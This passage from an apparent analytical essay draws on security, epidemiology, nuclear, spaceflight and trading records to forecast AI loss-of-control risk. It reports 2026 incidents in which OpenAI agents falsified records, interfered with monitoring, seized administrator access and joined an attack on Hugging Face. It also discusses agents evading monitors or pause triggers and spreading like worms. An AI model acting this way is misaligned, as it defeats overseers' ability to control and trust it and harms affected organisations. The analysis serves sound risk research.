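The escape rate therefore doesn't apply to AI. Epidemiology does offer a useful model, because misbehaviour that spreads between agents would also grow if each case caused more than one new case on average, and shrink if it caused fewer. But that average, which EleutherAI would like to measure for AI, can't be taken from a disease.

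The organisational lessons apply best to AI. Public health has rules about which diseases to report and to whom, and laboratories have safety standards that work well when people follow them. AI once had no body to receive incident reports, which critics cited as a flaw in the comparison. That gap was a better reason to copy public health's reporting system than to ignore it, and reporting rules in California and the European Union have since narrowed it.

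### Fields with human opponents

Fields in which the danger is other people are a better match for AI on capability. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them, draw heavily on protection against insider threats. Employees often need access they could misuse, such as a bank teller who could steal from customers' accounts or a programmer who could sabotage the company's code. Agents inside an AI company also need wide access to do their work, and like employees they can plan around the controls.

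Security against dishonest employees offers useful safeguards for AI, such as limiting what each person can access, but it is a poor source of numbers for forecasts. Dishonest employees have different motives and usually act alone, while thousands of copies of one model may share a motive. Security teams also lack a systematic way to show that their defences are sufficient, and rely mostly on checklists, common sense and staged attacks.

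When there is an opponent, a borrowed rate may also depend on the defences in place when it was measured. Los Angeles airport, for example, has used game theory to randomise how it allocates security resources, which limits the damage that even an attacker who responds as well as possible can do. Attacks at one gate may be rare only because guards are there. If managers took the low rate to mean the gate was safe and moved the guards, the rate could rise. For the same reason, a low rate of misbehaviour among closely watched agents doesn't predict what they would do unwatched.

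| Field | What it has in common with controlling AI | Where the comparison breaks | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-threat protection | Trusted workers may misuse their access | Employees are not copies of one another | Mechanisms and safeguards |
| Game-theoretic security | The defender must expect the opponent to respond | Defenders know less about AI's abilities and strategies | A shape: how attacks shift when defences change |
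| Computer security | Opponents exploit weaknesses in computers | Flaws usually arise between parts that people understand, but people do not understand a model's workings well | Mechanisms |
| Safety engineering | Engineers must argue that disaster is very unlikely | Bridges and chemical plants do not resist inspection | A method for building and checking the argument |
| Physical security | Guards rehearse against mock attackers | It has few general methods to copy | Realistic exercises |
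| History of political power | One group tries to control another with very different strengths | The settings are too different for specific advice | Broad lessons about organisations |

Safety engineering is an attractive model for AI because it has the most careful methods for showing that a system is safe, but those methods mainly deal with complicated systems that fail by accident. A forecaster who applies its accident rates to AI assumes that AI failures will also be accidental, which is one of the main points in dispute.

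### Is AI different?

People who reject a historical comparison usually claim that AI is different. Critics say such arguments have a poor forecasting record and can excuse any prediction. Defenders of a prediction can dismiss a reassuring base rate by saying that superintelligence falls outside the sample, a practical obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it, and good behavior in today's models by saying that these are not yet the kind that matters. Critics add that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery or how much the internet contributed to economic output, so first-principles predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

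Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology like electricity, meaning that it can transform society, but only as fast as people and institutions adapt. Electricity took nearly 40 years to affect productivity after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories and reorganise the work. They expect AI's effects to take decades too. They also expect that a system would have to perform well on less important decisions before it got power over important ones, and that companies would shut down and redesign any system that behaved badly. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, because better AI also improves the detection of deception and defenders can examine a model's internals.

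*The technology bucket error* objects that technology is not one thing, so "all tech" is not a valid reference class. A more specific objection is that no earlier technology worked against its own safeguards, for example by trying to mislead the people testing it. Bacteria do become resistant to drugs, and computer viruses do get past filters, but natural selection adapts the bacteria and human programmers adapt the viruses.

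This reply used to rest mostly on theory. It gained some evidence in 2026, when OpenAI's agents falsified records and tried to interfere with monitoring. The difference in capability is therefore real, but its size is uncertain because people stopped the agents once they understood what was happening.

The same events expose a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the risks mainly to deploying AI and much less to developing it. But AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own agents, so a rogue deployment could begin there long before hospitals or power companies adopt the same model. OpenAI also did not respond immediately to bad behaviour. It continued its tests despite early warning signs, though it did pause and tighten its controls after the attack on Hugging Face.

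The "normal technology" side's best answer is that institutions have plenty of experience with opponents, even though earlier machines were not opponents. Banks limit what a dishonest employee can do, so they don't need to make every employee honest. Defences outside the model, such as better-protected infrastructure, could similarly limit what a model can do, whatever its goals. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but want this kind of resilience to become central, with alignment as only one defence among several. The record of human insiders can't settle how well such resilience would hold against many copies of a very capable model.

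Both sides can make their claims testable. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If those predictions clearly failed, that would count against their view. Someone who thinks AI is different should say why a comparison with another technology fails and what evidence would show that they are wrong. For example, if successive models became much more capable but no better at evading monitors of fixed quality, that would weaken the claim that capability undermines safeguards.

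The sceptics also disagree with each other about base rates. Some treat the many failed warnings about technology as a reason to put the risk very low. But Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class, and that past cases can supply only qualitative insight. If they are right, history can't justify either a low estimate such as 0.01% or a high one such as 10%.

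They later called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends largely on events that no amount of measurement can predict.

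This distinction affects how reassuring a quiet period should be. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 2% a year. Another gives a 10% chance that the risk is 20% a year and a 90% chance that it is zero. Both expect a 2% risk in the first year. After five years without a catastrophe, the first still expects 2% for the following year, but the second expects only 0.7%, because the 20% risk now seems less likely. That update is valid only if the risk stays constant. Five quiet years with weaker models would give the second forecaster much weaker evidence about the risk from a model that had just learned to hide from its monitors.

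## What the record of software and network security shows

Computer security is the closest comparison for AI on capability, because the people who attack computers adapt to defences. It also has good data. Researchers have measured how long hundreds of software flaws went unreported after programmers introduced them, and have timed some outbreaks to the second. A forecaster still has to ask whether the cause behind each number also applies to AI, given differences in capability, scale and failure modes.

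### How long flaws survive

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), asked whether software becomes safer with age. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and collected 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. They searched older versions of the code to find when each flaw first appeared. The first version they studied already contained 87 of them.

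Half of those 87 flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. The true median is probably higher, because the data exclude flaws still undiscovered in 2005. But discoveries of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. By one statistical estimate, people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws, leaving about 40.

This contradicted Rescorla, who could not rule out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that people keep finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for long periods. If they do, patching hardly reduces the number of flaws left to find. Ozment and Schechter reply that his database did not reliably record when flaws first appeared. But they could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws in their own study. If researchers lost interest in the old code, reports would fall even if the code had not become more secure.

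Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox. In both programs, the number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time. The code that developers added in each new version showed no such trend, so they were not necessarily writing safer code. The programs improved because much of the old code stayed in place while people removed its flaws. In Ozment and Schechter's study, at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after seven and a half years.

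The same mechanism should work for the ordinary software around an AI model, such as programs that restrict its access and log its actions. It applies poorly to the model itself, because companies release new models every few months and training can change a model's behaviour in many situations at once. A new model is more like new code, which did not become steadily safer in 22 years of OpenBSD data.

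Public databases contain only disclosed flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses data on a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, from 2002 to 2016. The exploits targeted "zero-days", vulnerabilities without a public fix. They lasted 6.9 years on average after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the collection.

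Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may be unusual. It also notes that the 5.7% measures public disclosure, while critics of government secrecy mostly worry about rival spies who find the same flaw and say nothing. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the security company Exodus, puts an exploit's average life closer to one year, with a maximum of three. The source of an exploit may explain part of the gap, since those Ablon and Bogart's group had bought from third parties lasted only 1.4 years on average. A separate RAND report found averages of about three years for vulnerabilities in two kinds of IT infrastructure.

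These figures show that skilled people can have full access to a program's code for years and still miss serious flaws. None of the figures can be taken as the time a fault in an AI model would stay hidden. But people understand the inner workings of AI models much less well than they understand code, so many faults could go unfound until the model is retired, and some could pass unnoticed into its successor.

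### Three worms

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help, which makes it the nearest precedent for AI that spreads on its own.

| | Morris worm | Slammer | Conficker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared | November 1988 | January 2003 | November 2008 |
| Speed | Spread across the internet within hours | Doubled every 8.5 seconds at first | Grew for months |
| Machines reached | About 6,000, perhaps a tenth of the internet | At least 75,000, including over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | Millions; share uncertain |
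| Containment | Within days | Filters within an hour, too late to limit the spread | Defenders mostly cut off its authors in early 2009 |
| Left years later | Nothing significant | Restarting removed it, but unpatched machines could catch it again | Nearly a million infected machines after six years |

The figures for the Morris worm are rough guesses from the time. Slammer's are much more reliable, because *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from traffic to monitored networks. The fastest comparable worm the paper cites, Code Red in 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. A forecaster who used Code Red as the base rate would have underestimated Slammer's speed by a factor of about 260. But in 2002 some of the same researchers had predicted worms this fast by working out what limited a worm's speed.

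If a worm doubles every d minutes, it takes about d × log₂(N) minutes to grow from one machine to N. This gives 2.3 minutes for Slammer, which infected 75,000 machines, though it took longer in practice because its own traffic clogged the networks. For Code Red, which infected 359,000 machines, it gives about 11 hours. People can intervene within 11 hours, but only automatic defences could have limited Slammer.

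A complete AI model would be much harder to copy than Slammer, which fitted into 404 bytes. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, expected leading models to take up 8 terabytes by December 2026, about 20 billion times as much. Sending one would take a week over a 100-megabit connection and nearly two hours over a 10-gigabit one. If every copy made another in that time, reaching 75,000 machines would take four months on the slower connection and a little over a day on the faster one. Each copy would also need powerful specialised chips, which are much rarer than the database servers Slammer infected. But misbehaviour can spread without the model being copied. OpenAI's agents influenced one another through messages in July 2026, and a short message to a running agent is as easy to send as a worm.

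The Conficker worm is the best evidence on what happens after containment. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the worm's creators updated it several times to help it spread and to make their control harder to break. From early 2009, an industry group took over the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions. This mostly worked, although two small errors in March let the creators back into part of the network. Six years later, with the creators long gone, nearly a million machines were still infected. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infected machines were also hard to count because many changed IP address repeatedly, and in 2013 they appeared under 120 million addresses.

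These worms did not adapt on their own. Slammer repeated the same few instructions, including bugs that kept individual copies from reaching much of the internet. Conficker adapted only while its creators could send it updates, so cutting off their access left a million infected machines with nobody directing them. A million leftover AI agents could be much more dangerous, because each might be able to plan without outside instructions.

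The record suggests that defences against self-spreading AI must be automatic and already in place if it spreads fast, and that complete removal is unlikely once copies reach neglected machines. Forecasters can't use the record to predict how often such outbreaks would start or whether containment would hold against an AI that keeps planning.

### Agents as insiders

A company that uses an AI agent gives it a login, a task and access to its systems, so the agent doesn't need to break in as a worm does. It is more like an employee than an outside attacker. RAND's five-level scale of attackers, which Dean uses, puts disgruntled employees on the same level as world-renowned criminal hacking groups, because access can make up for a lack of skill. An agent could therefore be dangerous well before it was good enough at hacking to attack the same company from outside.

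Dean also estimates how many employees of a leading AI company pass on its secrets, using the Manhattan Project as a base rate. About 0.5% of the project's 1,000 most important people were spies. In a poll of ten participants in a security forecasting session, the average estimate was a 51% chance that 200 top researchers on a US government AI project would include a spy or someone under coercion. If each researcher is an independent risk, that implies a rate of about 0.36%, close to the Manhattan Project figure.

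This is a reasonable reference class for human employees, but not for AI agents. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of being disloyal, the expected number of disloyal people is five, and the chance of having none is under 1%. If 1,000 copies of a model all share the same loyalties, and there is a 0.5% chance that these are harmful, the expected number is still five, but there is a 99.5% chance that no copies are disloyal and a 0.5% chance that all of them are. Five disloyal employees have 995 colleagues who might notice them, but if all the copies are disloyal, there are no loyal copies to raise the alarm.

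Real agents fall between these extremes because copies of a model receive different tasks and messages. A rate based on human spies would not have predicted that more than half of the OpenAI agents in contact with one another in July 2026 would join the attack on Hugging Face. The human rate also reflects background checks, loyalty to colleagues and fear of prison, which don't apply to models in the same way.

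Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recommends that people who build systems around agents assume the model is as malicious as possible. The damage it can do then depends mainly on the access they give it, though limiting that access also makes the agent less useful. Engineers can use this approach without knowing how often agents misbehave, but it does not give forecasters a probability.

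### The cycle of attack and patch

Developers often make models safer through fine-tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model, for example, to refuse harmful requests. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that this repeats a cycle seen in computer security. Someone finds a way around the training, the developer fixes that weakness, and someone finds another. Even bloggers can maintain working attacks, while defences take substantial effort and often fail against new methods. One very simple attack worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

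The main precedent Williams-King and colleagues use is memory errors, which let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory that should be off limits. After decades of work on defences, these errors still make up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. The lasting remedies are to use programming languages that rule them out or to prove mathematically that a program has none. Preventing bugs this carefully is expensive. Average professional code has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, so a 400,000-line program would have at least 6,000. NASA got one program of that size down to about four bugs in total, but spent around $30 million a year to do it. Williams-King and colleagues predict that attackers will keep defeating AI safety training until developers find more principled defences.

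The argument assumes that safety training works like a software patch, fixing particular flaws without changing the model's general disposition. That seems fair when outsiders can try as often as they like to get forbidden answers. But in a loss of control, the opponent could be the model itself, and training might change what it tries to do. The results for GPT-6 Astra fit both views. It never attacked the off-limits service that its predecessor often attacked, but it completed simulated supply-chain attacks more often.

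The OpenBSD record also suggests that patching can make a system safer, as long as the fixes stay in place. Developers could test whether this holds for AI by rerunning old safety tests on each new model, and could publish how many fixed problems return.

Williams-King and colleagues make another comparison, which holds even if safety training does change a model's disposition. Malicious software often behaves harmlessly when it detects that it is running on an analyst's test machine. Analysts therefore have long experience with clean results that prove little, and evaluation awareness now creates the same problem for AI.

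### Living with insecure computers

The same history can also support the opposite conclusion, that society may be able to cope with insecure AI because it has coped with insecure computers for decades. Slammer caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of action, but the damage was temporary. Since vulnerabilities can stay hidden for years without causing a catastrophe, a forecaster might also assign a low risk to flawed AI.

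This inference assumes that capable attackers will remain scarce and will have reasons to hold back. Slammer carried no destructive code, and Moore and colleagues thought its effects would probably have been far more severe if it had. Conficker's network was used to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people, a business that depends on victims having working computers. Skilled human attackers also need to earn a living and can go to prison. AI could greatly increase the supply of skilled labor, and a system pursuing its own aims might not need its victims' computers to keep working.

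The argument also depends on people being able to recover after an attack. That is a reasonable assumption for most fraud and data theft, where banks can refund customers and companies can restore their systems. A forecaster can't assume it for a loss of control, which is defined partly as being hard to recover from.

### How AI is changing the record

Most of these data come from years when people did nearly all the searching for flaws. Rescorla's July 2026 draft cites a Mozilla report that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser. At the average pace in Shi and colleagues' data, finding that many would take about 18 months.

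Rescorla judges that AI currently favours attackers, because they can use similar tools to find the same flaws as defenders and exploit them before everyone has installed a fix. Software maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers using AI, which suggests that Ablon and Bogart's low rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year is out of date. That rate would rise to about 44% if outsiders searched ten times as hard and the hazard of discovery rose in proportion.

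In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and the centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This somewhat supports the view that society can adapt, at least when humans direct the attacks.

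Defenders gained new tools too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Engineers had previously needed 20 person-years to verify the core of one operating system, seL4. For ordinary software, this greatly reduces the work needed to build the kind of defence that Williams-King and colleagues wanted. Such proofs could also help contain AI agents, although they don't show what an agent will try to do. Even a more capable agent can't break a property that has a valid proof, but it might find an attack that the proof doesn't cover.

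Better code also helps only the people who install it. Microsoft had published fixes before both Slammer and Conficker appeared, but a third of machines still lacked the Conficker fix a few months later. Forecasters should therefore rely less on old figures for how quickly people find flaws than on the evidence that many are slow to install fixes.

### Checking the AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's April 2025 forecast uses some of this record to make predictions for specific dates. It combines RAND's levels of security, the Manhattan Project's spy rate and small polls of security workshop participants with a projection of AI's hacking skill. The table compares the forecast's December 2026 figures for the scenario's leading American AI company with what happened.

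| Forecast for December 2026 | Evidence by early December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the speed of AI research | METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | Close |
| AI solves half of the hacking tasks that take five experts 5 hours | METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for one person, mainly on software tasks | Not directly comparable |
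| An AI has a 1% chance of taking over part of its own servers | OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a computing cluster in July | Depends on the definition |
| An AI has under a 1% chance of copying itself out of its data centre | None of the 2026 incidents described earlier involved this | Consistent, but weak evidence |
| 20 of 2,000 employees with access to key secrets leak them | No public count exists | Unknown |

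The forecast about servers is the most relevant to control, but Dean defines the event in two ways. In the summary, an AI succeeds if it can run unmonitored work while people either don't know about it or can't regain control without shutting the computers down completely. The later definition leaves out the case where people don't know. OpenAI's agents arguably met the first definition, since several days passed before an alert revealed their activity in the company's systems, but they did not clearly meet the second.

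The 1% is also the chance that each attempt succeeds, not the chance that a takeover happens by December. With 100 independent attempts, a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A single success in July therefore can't show that the estimate was too low unless somebody knows how many times agents tried.

The poll respondents expected this kind of takeover to require much greater skill. Their estimates averaged 271 days, which Dean treats as roughly a year of work for a team of five experts. The projection reaches that level around October 2027. But the respondents were asked about a data centre able to withstand ordinary operations by state intelligence agencies, and Dean expected American companies to be one security level below that in December 2026. The July access therefore doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it does show that a threshold for AI capability is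 useful only for the level of security it assumes.

Most of the forecast's large changes come later. Dean's success rate for taking over part of the servers rises to 5% in April 2027, 30% in August and 80% in December. The company could also check these figures with the isolated test suggested earlier for Cotra's forecast, by giving its best model a fixed number of attempts and publishing how many succeeded.

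## What the records of nuclear power, spaceflight and automated trading show

An AI company that estimates how often its agents could take over its servers is judging the risk of its own product, and outsiders rarely have the data to check the estimate. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight were once in a similar position. They estimated the probability of disasters that had never happened, then ran the systems for decades, so forecasters can now compare those estimates with the results.

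### How engineers estimate an accident that has never happened

The usual method, probabilistic risk assessment, works out the rate of a rare accident from smaller failures that are common enough to count. Engineers first list initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and estimate how often each occurs. An event tree then follows each one through the safety systems that should contain it, branching according to which systems work. To find the chance that a system fails, engineers draw a fault tree, which traces the failure back to stuck valves, broken pumps and human mistakes. They multiply the probabilities along each branch that ends in an accident, then add up the branches:

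F = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

Here F is the yearly accident rate, fᵢ is how often initiating event i happens in a year, and each p is the chance that the next safeguard fails, given everything that has already gone wrong on that branch.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years. Each of its two backup generators fails one time in 50, and half the time nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance that the fuel overheats this way is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100,000. A pipe break (once in 500 years) followed by a failure of emergency cooling (one time in 200) adds the same amount, for a total of 1 in 50,000. But if a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both at once, such as a flood, the total rises to about 1 in 15,000. An initiating event that nobody listed would raise the true risk further, and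 analysts could not detect the omission from the arithmetic alone.

### The 1975 reactor forecast

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full assessment of this kind for nuclear plants. It put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Commercial reactors of the type it covered had then run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record alone could not rule out a rate as high as 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so support for the much lower estimate came almost entirely from the study's calculation.

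Some officials also wanted reassurance. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, traces the project to the Atomic Energy Commission's role as a promoter of nuclear power. An outside review later praised the method but criticised the executive summary for its "soothing tones" and for ignoring the uncertainty. The NRC disavowed the summary two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979.

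The size of the error depends on what one counts. The table's first count comes from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study. The others use data from the NRC's answers to common questions about risk assessment.

| What counts as an accident | Record | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
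|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts worldwide to 2012, with Fukushima as one | 3 in 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Damaged reactors worldwide, without doubtful cases | 6 in 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 8 |
| Damaged reactors worldwide, with doubtful cases | 11 in 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |
| Core damage in US water-cooled reactors | 1 in 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 | 5 |

The two middle rows count Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted there in 2011. That matches an estimate stated per reactor, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not independent evidence. The multiples also depend on the period counted. Benjamin and colleagues note that the first two core melts, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, came within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate. There has been no core melt since Fukushima. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, listed 417 operating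 reactors in July 2026, so the world total is now roughly 21,000 reactor-years, and the first row's multiple has fallen to about three.

Only the last row covers the kind of reactor that the 1975 study analysed, and it is the weakest evidence of error. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years would be about 17%. The NRC objects to the worldwide counts because they treat all reactors as interchangeable and ignore decades of safety improvements. Accidents were so few that people could also use the record to defend the study's estimate. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, argued after Three Mile Island, and five years before Chernobyl, that experience showed the core-melt estimate could not be too low.

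The causes of the accidents are more informative than the multiples. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a risk that analysts already recognised. At Three Mile Island, poor diagnostic equipment in the control room helped turn a fault into a core melt, a factor the 1975 calculation left out. At Chernobyl, operators made mistakes of a kind that risk analyses did not then cover. Counting Fukushima alone gives 1 in 15,000, close to the forecast. One accident can't confirm a rate, but the pattern suggests that the study erred mainly by omission. The study was still useful for finding weak points. Wellock notes that it identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important risks, and both played a part at Three Mile Island.

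### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers made a much larger error. They put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, according to Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of Challenger. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers therefore understated the risk by a factor of about 1.5, and the managers by a factor of about 1,500.

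Two losses are too few to estimate the risk precisely. The 95% interval for the average risk per flight runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, so the engineers' estimate may have been exactly right. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was wrong, because at that risk the chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

The managers' figure did not come from a calculation like the reactor study's. Officials argued instead that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." The outside view would have given NASA a far better estimate. A safety officer had found 121 failures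 in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. Feynman thought that great care might bring the failure rate of a solid-fuel rocket below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

NASA also treated survival as proof of safety. The designers had not intended hot gas to erode the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets, but it had done so on earlier flights. When the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that any erosion meant something was wrong, and compared the reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. An AI company could make the same mistake if it let tests continue after an alert, as OpenAI did in June 2026.

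A string of successes can hide a very high risk. NASA later used 30 years of Shuttle experience to recalculate the risk at each stage of the program. Benjamin and colleagues report a 1 in 12 risk of losing the Shuttle on its first flight. Hamlin (2011) reports in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights. If it was 1 in 12 throughout, NASA had about a 12% chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a Shuttle. Hamlin found that the risk fell mainly in steps, after accidents had revealed its causes. The estimated risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank, because more debris hit the Shuttle.

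### Correcting for optimism

Benjamin and colleagues tried to turn this history into a rule for new systems. An engineer calculates the known risks, then multiplies the result to allow for unknown and underestimated ones. They suggest a multiplier of about two for familiar technology that a company develops without much time pressure. For new technology developed under significant pressure, when cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, they suggest about five, and as much as ten in extreme cases. A mature system with at least 125 flights needs no correction if its risk has levelled off.

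A forecaster can't use the rule's highest multiplier, ten, as an upper limit on how wrong an AI developer might be, even though companies racing to release new models would seem to belong at that end of the range. The rule assumes a full risk assessment that agrees with the record of similar, well-tested systems, and AI agents have no such record. Multiplying the Shuttle managers' estimate by ten would still have left it about 150 times too low. The records of these technologies justify distrusting a developer's very low risk estimate, especially one far below anything experience could confirm, but they don't show what the right estimate is.

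Rockets that entered service between 1957 and 1999 failed in 28% of their first five launches, compared with about 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after tests and early flights have exposed many of its faults. AI companies replace their models so quickly that a model may spend its whole working life in a similar early period, when failures are more common.

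A better approach than multiplying is to treat the developer's estimate as one piece of evidence among others. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) did this for reactors. They began with operating experience, including near misses, then added the 1975 study's estimate as an expert's opinion, with a model of its credibility that took account of the critics. In a simpler version, the forecaster decides how many flights' worth of evidence, n, the developer's estimate q deserves. After k losses in T flights, the combined estimate is

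(nq + k) / (n + T)

If the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 counts as 100 flights of evidence, two losses in 135 flights change it to 1 in 117. If it counts as 100,000 flights, the losses hardly matter and the result is 1 in 33,000. An estimate's weight should depend on the tests and experience behind it, not on how small it is. Before the first flight, the formula just returns the developer's estimate, which is one reason to include near misses.

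All these cases are also famous because something went wrong. Accurate estimates don't prompt public inquiries, so a list of disasters will exaggerate how often developers are too optimistic. Experts are sometimes too pessimistic. The NRC reports that early reactor assessments relied on expert judgement for the frequency of initiating events, and that these estimates were higher than the frequencies in later statistics. Its data on individual components generally agreed with the rates in the assessments.

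Commercial aviation is a well-known example of a dangerous technology becoming much safer. MIT researcher Arnold Barnett calculated that the risk of dying on an airline flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. AI developers could investigate accidents as the airline industry does, but they can't count on the same rate of improvement, because AI models change much faster than aircraft.

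### When machines act faster than people

Trading firms let automated systems act within fractions of a second long before AI agents existed. On 6 May 2010, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It based its selling speed on trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs rapidly traded contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. US share prices plunged within minutes, temporarily erasing about $1 trillion in market value.

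The fall in the futures market ended after an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes. Some shares had meanwhile traded for as little as a cent, and the authorities later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The safeguard had worked without anyone understanding the cause of the fall, which US market regulators took almost five months to explain in a joint report.

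Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital had to find the cause of a software failure while the losses grew. On 1 August 2012, new software was missing from one of the firm's eight servers, and an obsolete function there began sending orders without stopping. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades and lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but nobody acted on them. In one attempted fix, staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The losses stopped only when they halted the system.

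Pausing first and diagnosing later should work for AI agents too, provided the pause doesn't cause serious harm. The trading record is weaker evidence of how reliable such a pause would be, because neither trading program was trying to keep running. An AI agent that knew what triggered the pause might work just slowly enough to avoid it.

### Whether complex systems must have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in hidden and unexpected ways. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before operators can understand what is happening. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

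Researchers on high-reliability organisations came to a more hopeful view by studying groups that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews. Benjamin and colleagues list the features these organisations share: leaders who put safety first, backup staff as well as backup equipment, a culture of reliability, and a commitment to learning from mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found enough close calls to favour Perrow's theory, although none had led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

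Perrow's theory is hard to use in a forecast because an "inevitable" accident could happen once in ten years or once in 10,000. Aviation accidents have become much rarer, which is evidence against any version of the theory in which they can't. But reliable organisations need time to respond and small failures to learn from, and AI could reduce both, because agents can influence one another within minutes and could hide their failures from overseers. A forecaster could check whether AI companies have the features of reliable organisations, for instance by measuring how often staff investigate a warning before resuming work.

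### Loss of control as an engineering problem

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as keeping a system within set limits. In this model, accidents happen when that control is inadequate, even if every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the model and its method of analysis, STPA, to AI.

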